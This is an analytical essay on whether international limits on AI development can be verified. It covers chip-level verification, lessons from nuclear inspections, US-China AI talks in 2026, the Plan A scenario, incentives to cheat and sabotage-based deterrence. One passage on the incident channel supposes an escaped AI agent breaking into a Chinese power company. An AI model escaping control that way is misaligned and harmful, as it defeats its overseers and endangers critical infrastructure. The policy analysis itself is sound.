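If communication between groups of chips were limited, training would take about six years to reach even the EU's compute threshold. This is one of the more promising ideas for military sites, because it limits what the chips can do together and reveals little about what they are doing. But developers keep finding ways to train models with less communication. Much of reinforcement learning also consists of generating answers, and separate groups of chips could generate these and send them elsewhere.

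#### Measurements that reveal only agreed facts

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. A detector measured the material in a closed container, but its electronics showed the inspector only a green or red light. Green meant that the plutonium was weapons-grade and weighed more than an agreed amount. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

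States could test a secret model inside a protected part of a chip and release only a pass or a fail. Nvidia already sells chips with a similar feature, called confidential computing, but this protection may not withstand a government that has physical access to the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Even a reliable pass would show only that the model met the test's criteria.

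#### Hardware that both sides trust

The host fears that a measuring device will leak secrets, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it. They could build ten identical devices together and let the inspectors pick one to install and several others to take apart at home. If the host had rigged all ten, the inspectors would probably find out. If it had rigged just one, the inspectors would have only a one in ten chance of installing it.

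The two sides could use a similar procedure to build a small data centre that they both trust, where inspectors would rerun samples of each side's training. Military code and data would have to enter the building, which would be a large concession for an air force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists such sites among the projects that governments would have to start early.

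A more powerful device would sit beside each chip, check its work and control which other chips it could communicate with. The same report estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. But a device that can disconnect a rival's military computers is close to a weapon. Baker and his co-authors suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it. A defence ministry might still refuse to depend on foreigners' restraint during a war.

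#### Why weapons are harder than data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that rules on large data centres could become verifiable within a few years, but that rules on AI in weapons face severe political obstacles. A data centre is large, expensive and fixed in place, whereas a drone may need only a software update to start choosing its own targets, and an army could install that update after inspectors leave. To check the software properly, inspectors would also have to see how the drone recognises its targets, and that information would help an enemy fool it.

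A cap on the size of military models may therefore be easier to verify than a promise to keep people in charge of weapons, though governments have so far been much more willing to make the promise.

### The record of nuclear inspections

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though their weaker predecessors had some. The IAEA's old safeguards, for example, missed Iraq's secret enrichment. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI development could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements has been.

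This record, like the history of secret weapons programmes, includes only the violations that somebody found. States also accept intrusive inspections mainly when they want an agreement to last, so the good results may partly reflect which states agreed to be inspected.

A treaty can also remain in force after its inspections end. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and its inspections ended in 2001. According to US intelligence, Russia started to develop a banned missile within a few years. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Chips change much faster than missiles, so an AI agreement could become unreliable much sooner after inspections stopped.

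### Three inspections or seven?

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union nearly agreed to ban all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would be spies.

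The Americans had once asked for about 20 inspections a year. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, because he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat this would be enough. Dean denied it. The Americans came down to seven but no further, because the Senate had to approve any treaty and many senators thought seven was already too few. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and the Americans had then made him look foolish.

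The difference between three and seven inspections mattered less than how many tremors instruments could rule out as tests. Suppose five of a year's 100 unexplained tremors are secret tests, and inspectors choose which tremors to investigate at random. Seven inspections have a 31 percent chance of finding at least one test, and three have a 14 percent chance. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to 20, three inspections have a 60 percent chance. Similarly, good chip records could make a few visits to military data centres much more useful, and a defence ministry would accept a few visits more readily than many.

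The three governments gave up on the underground ban. The treaty they signed in August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no inspections. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than 1,000 tests underground. An AI agreement could similarly limit giant civilian training runs but leave classified work unrestricted.

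Joint experiments later made some progress on verifying limits on underground tests. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed checks for a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests, and the treaty came into force. The United States and China could likewise try out inspection methods at an ordinary data centre before they agree on any limits.

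### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gave the American deadline as "by November".

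It is unclear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

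Bessent's account is the main evidence for this agreement, which appeared in no written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they have not yet settled which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A general who approves a list of 1,000 targets chosen by a model might satisfy Bessent's wording.

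The incident channel is a more practical step, though it also lacks detail. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. If an escaped AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call could persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. The call would be hardest to make if the agent belonged to the US military, because officials would have to reveal a classified system to explain the accident.

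Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects further dialogue but thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

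### Declarations on military AI

Larger groups of states have also made promises about military AI. Several came from the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which began in the Netherlands in 2023. The United States drew up a separate Political Declaration that nearly 60 states have endorsed.

| Commitment | Date | United States | China | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
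| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Responsible use of military AI and more international discussion |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Legal reviews, testing, trained staff, senior oversight and the ability to switch systems off |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Human responsibility for military AI and human control over nuclear weapons |
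| Biden-Xi understanding | November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Human responsibility, testing, training and clear chains of command |
| Trump-Xi understanding | November 2026 | Announced by Bessent | Not confirmed in writing | Human involvement in major military operations |

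Support for the REAIM texts has shrunk. About 60 states endorsed the Seoul text, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed the text adopted there. None of the six commitments is legally binding or gives anyone a right to inspect. They all concern how armed forces use AI, and none limits the capability of the models they may train.

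## Does the prospect of secret programmes defeat the case for regulation?

Secret programmes weaken the case for rules that bind only one country's companies, but they do not defeat the case for regulation. A programme hidden from other states would probably have too few chips to keep up with the frontier, unless it stole a model or found a way to train one with far fewer chips. A programme that a government funds openly and exempts from its own laws could keep up more easily.

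### The argument and its supporters

The argument against regulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States can run AI programmes in secret.
2. Secret programmes can keep pace with the frontier.
3. Civilian rules cannot reach them.
4. Regulation therefore only slows the companies that obey it, and hands the lead to whoever works in secret.

Supporters of this argument usually make only part of it. Aschenbrenner comes closest to making all of it, since he distrusts licensing, expects the national security state to take over and wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harris brothers argue for a secure national project that would also disrupt rival ones. Ylli Bajraktari of the think tank SCSP calls the competition with China zero-sum. "Whoever ends up being the first will set the rules of the road," he said at an event reported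 by George Washington University. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this view's influence on the Biden administration to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including SCSP and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Some of them stood to profit from a race, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false.

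The first premise is true, although larger programmes are harder to hide. The third is true of most AI laws once a model is purely military. But even if all three were true, the conclusion would not follow for every kind of rule. For example, the EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to protect them from theft, which makes it harder for a secret programme to steal one.

### The covert project in Plan A

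The most detailed public attempt to test the second premise is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a course it calls Plan A. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can monitor, and to make AI research public. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and move on to superintelligence in 2040.

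In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the covert project has

500,000 ÷ 200 million = 0.25 percent.

That is still a lot of computing power by today's standards, enough to complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example in 29 days. The authors expect the project to fall behind because everyone else has so much more, for both research and training. Their middle estimate of what China could divert is three times larger, so this isn't their worst case.

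One of the scenario's authors told a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

A separate model by an economist gives a rough idea of how much that would slow the project down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a developer needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast. The model also borrows an AI Futures Project estimate that a leading developer would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That developer's computing power doubles every six months. If it had to make do with the chips it started with, it would need about 32 months. A covert project with a thirtieth of those chips, and no way to get more, would need

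32 × √30 ≈ 175 months,

or more than 14 years. But Gan assumed the relationship between chips and research speed and did not measure it. If a developer needed 16 times the chips to go twice as fast, chips would matter less, and the same calculation would give less than five years. The second premise therefore depends heavily on how much AI research can be done with few chips.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the author who replied gave a covert project around a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or degrading badly by then. These are judgments about an imagined world, but they suggest that the authors worry more about the agreement collapsing than about someone secretly getting around it.

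None of this applies to a programme that a state does not need to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income is equivalent to about $122 billion a year. At $45,000 each, that would buy about 2.7 million H100s a year, more than five times the covert project's whole stock. An exempt programme could therefore keep pace if a legislature funded it.

### Leaks, theft and cheaper training

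A covert project can read what other researchers publish. Plan A makes this easier by requiring companies to disclose their methods, so it is meant to hold back new algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more chips. One of the group wrote in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." In Gan's main example, a country six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of China, but it shows how much a secret programme might gain from an open rival.

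Stealing a finished model would help even more, because the thief would not have to train it. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China had growing reasons to steal American AI. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available at the time, so China could learn the model's capabilities only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which are valuable to spies even without the models.

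A covert project with a stolen model would catch up with the frontier on the day of the theft. It would then have only its own few chips to improve the model, so it would probably start to fall behind again. Under Plan A, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Ordinary commercial data centres have no such limit on their connections.

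The case for regulation would be weakest if dangerous AI could be trained with very little computing power. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university department's hardware is enough, agreements between states that distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could hide a few such computers. Readers of AI Futures Project's announcement disagree about how likely this is. One thinks researchers will probably find a far more efficient learning algorithm. Another thinks a small laboratory is unlikely to find one, because they believe about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Replying to a similar worry, one of the scenario's authors pointed out that people have long tried to copy the brain's design without success.

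CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* warns that Chinese organisations may have routes to advanced AI that use less computing power, and cites DeepSeek's rapid rise with fewer resources. DeepSeek is good evidence that a company can get close to the frontier with limited resources, but weaker evidence that it can get ahead, since DeepSeek could learn from what others had already done.

### Would the agreement last?

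Critics of Plan A mostly accept that inspectors could count chips, but doubt that governments would keep letting them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, which makes it attractive in Beijing and hard to accept in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would have the opposite problem. *AI 2040* gives its own scenario only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

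*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it is in use. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese ones do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives in. States usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than what exists now, and invited critics to propose a better one.

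Arms control agreements do not always last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the American and Russian nuclear treaties held for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The proposed deal is therefore meant to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

If the agreement collapsed, the world could also be worse prepared than before. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calls the chips that would pile up while it held "dry tinder", because developers could quickly switch them to an all-out race. Some readers would rather destroy the most advanced chip factories, so that a new race would take 10 to 20 years to get going. But that would make hidden chips more valuable. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might matter a great deal in a world that had stopped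 making new ones.

### When cheating pays

A government that cares only about its own gains and losses will obey an agreement if

chance of detection × penalty > expected gain from cheating.

Suppose a government expects to gain $100 billion from a secret training run but would lose $400 billion in trade and technology if other countries caught it. It should follow the rules if the chance of detection is above 25 percent, and satellites, chip records and whistleblowers might well make detection that likely.

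Now suppose the run would give the government a decisive advantage, so large that its rivals could no longer resist it, and that the government values this at $10 trillion. To deter the run, the chance of detection would have to be above 2,500 percent, which is impossible. Even certain detection would not deter the government unless the penalty were 25 times larger. A state with that advantage might also be able to stop anyone from imposing the penalty.

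Detection can still work by reducing what a secret programme gains. If rivals find the programme early enough, they can restart their own development before it finishes and prevent it from gaining an advantage. Gan calls the time they have to do this the response window. Chips continue to improve and accumulate during a pause, so a cheat needs less time to pull ahead and the window gets shorter. In Gan's main example, a follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six over two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs would keep the agreement worthwhile for about 32 months, while doubling them would mean it was not worthwhile even at the start.

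Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, longer than any of these results. That is a good reason to limit the supply of new chips during a pause or to keep making inspections cheaper, though the numbers come from an illustrative model and so do not show that the plan would fail.

In the same model, a detection chance of about 32 percent can deter cheating. A government that cheated anyway would still go undetected about 68 percent of the time. This deterrence protects much less against a reckless government than against a cautious one that agrees with the calculation.

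A government that cheats might also risk its own destruction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses whether a better chance of winning the race is worth a higher chance of catastrophe. If cheating added 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 10 points to the chance of catastrophe, a government should cheat only if winning would be worth more than half of what it would lose in a catastrophe. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that fear of catastrophe would deter cheating. He thinks governments that considered AI very dangerous would agree on a stricter limit but still have a reason to break it.

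### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, they sabotage the project before it finishes. Every state expects this, so none tries. The paper argues that AI projects are easy enough to spy on and sabotage that this is already the default situation.

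The sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, secretly corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. States have often sabotaged rivals' weapons projects. British and American agents, for example, sabotaged equipment that Khan's network was shipping.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike, and two nuclear powers would be in a dangerously unstable position if each had to threaten to bomb the other's data centres.

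Another weakness is that no instrument shows when a rival's AI is about to become decisive, whereas radar can detect a missile launch within minutes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this to nuclear deterrence with the radar replaced by a panel of experts who disagree about whether anyone has launched. The paper uses the comparison to criticise a related part of Plan A, under which each country could destroy the other's newest AI chips. Friedman thinks that leaving data centres exposed in this way would tempt each side to attack first in a crisis.

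A state also cannot sabotage a project it has not found. MAIM could deter a huge programme at a known location, but a well-hidden one would escape MAIM as easily as it would escape a treaty. The threat of attack would also give states a strong reason to hide their projects. And a state could start a war over a programme that did not exist, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence, but starts from the same assumptions as supporters of a race. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. If so, a state that sees a rival getting close has a strong reason to attack before the rival succeeds. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control the AI, and would concentrate power in ways that threaten democracy.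 A government that races to become more secure could therefore end up less secure.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table gives one government's results on an invented scale, where higher is better.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
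|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 3 |

With these numbers, the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be holding back too. If winning the race alone were worth 12 instead of 7, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the government should race whatever it believed about its rival.

Secret programmes make a trust dilemma harder to solve. Two governments that would both rather hold back could end up racing because each suspects the other of having a hidden laboratory. Even imperfect inspections could restore enough confidence, since each government needs only to think that its rival is probably complying.

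The main disagreement is over whether a leader would rather win the AI race alone or join rivals in holding back. A president who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously may value a lone victory less than one who dismisses that risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leaders would still have to share enough of the model's assumptions about the danger.

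### Effects on armed forces and classified laboratories

A rule that slows commercial laboratories also slows the armed forces that buy from them, and it can slow a rival's military too. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the Chinese military is buying models trained with American chips or on the outputs of American models. If the best American models improved more slowly, the developers who supply the Chinese military would have less to copy.

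Gan's model includes a similar effect. A country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it would have fewer new ideas to borrow as it got closer. A leading country could therefore pause for somewhat longer than its lead. But the model also partly supports the critics of regulation. If the follower keeps racing, some domestic rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the risk to the world, because they let the follower catch up when AI is already very powerful.

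Strict rules could also push work into classified projects. Suppose a country bans large commercial training runs but exempts its defence ministry. If 2,000 people work on frontier models and 5 percent of them move to a new government laboratory, the loss of 100 people would have little effect on the companies but would give the laboratory an experienced team. The government could also buy or rent the chips that the companies were no longer allowed to use for training.

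There is no public evidence that an AI law has had this effect yet, and existing laws are probably too mild to cause it. Moving to a secret programme would also be difficult for many researchers. American security clearances normally require citizenship, which rules out much of the industry's foreign-born staff. Others would not want to move. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. People who want the work to slow down are unlikely to want to continue it in secret.

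Rules that restrict knowledge could have a stronger effect than rules that restrict training. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed letting only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced AI methods, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen if those researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, the public would not, and either government could use it without the other finding out. Secrecy would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge to companies and criminals, but the two states most able to exploit that knowledge would still have it.

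### Amodei's call and Trump's refusal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, it proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

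President Trump rejected the idea within two days. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he said, insisting that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote these remarks from the New York Times. He also said that the country needed only a smart president to keep AI under control. Later that month, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

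Amodei's first two steps would not cover a secret government programme, because evaluators inside Anthropic cannot inspect a defence laboratory and companies cannot make promises for an army. Only cooperation between countries could cover such a programme. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since an agreed pace would make it harder for competitors to overtake Anthropic.

Trump's refusal makes most sense if China is racing and close behind. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint might provoke it to do so. CSET says that the two countries are already racing to build AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. These claims are compatible, because a government can want AGI without taking every risk to get it first. But CSET warns that the United States and its allies have no reliable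 system for tracking China's progress in AI, so Trump may not know how close the race is.
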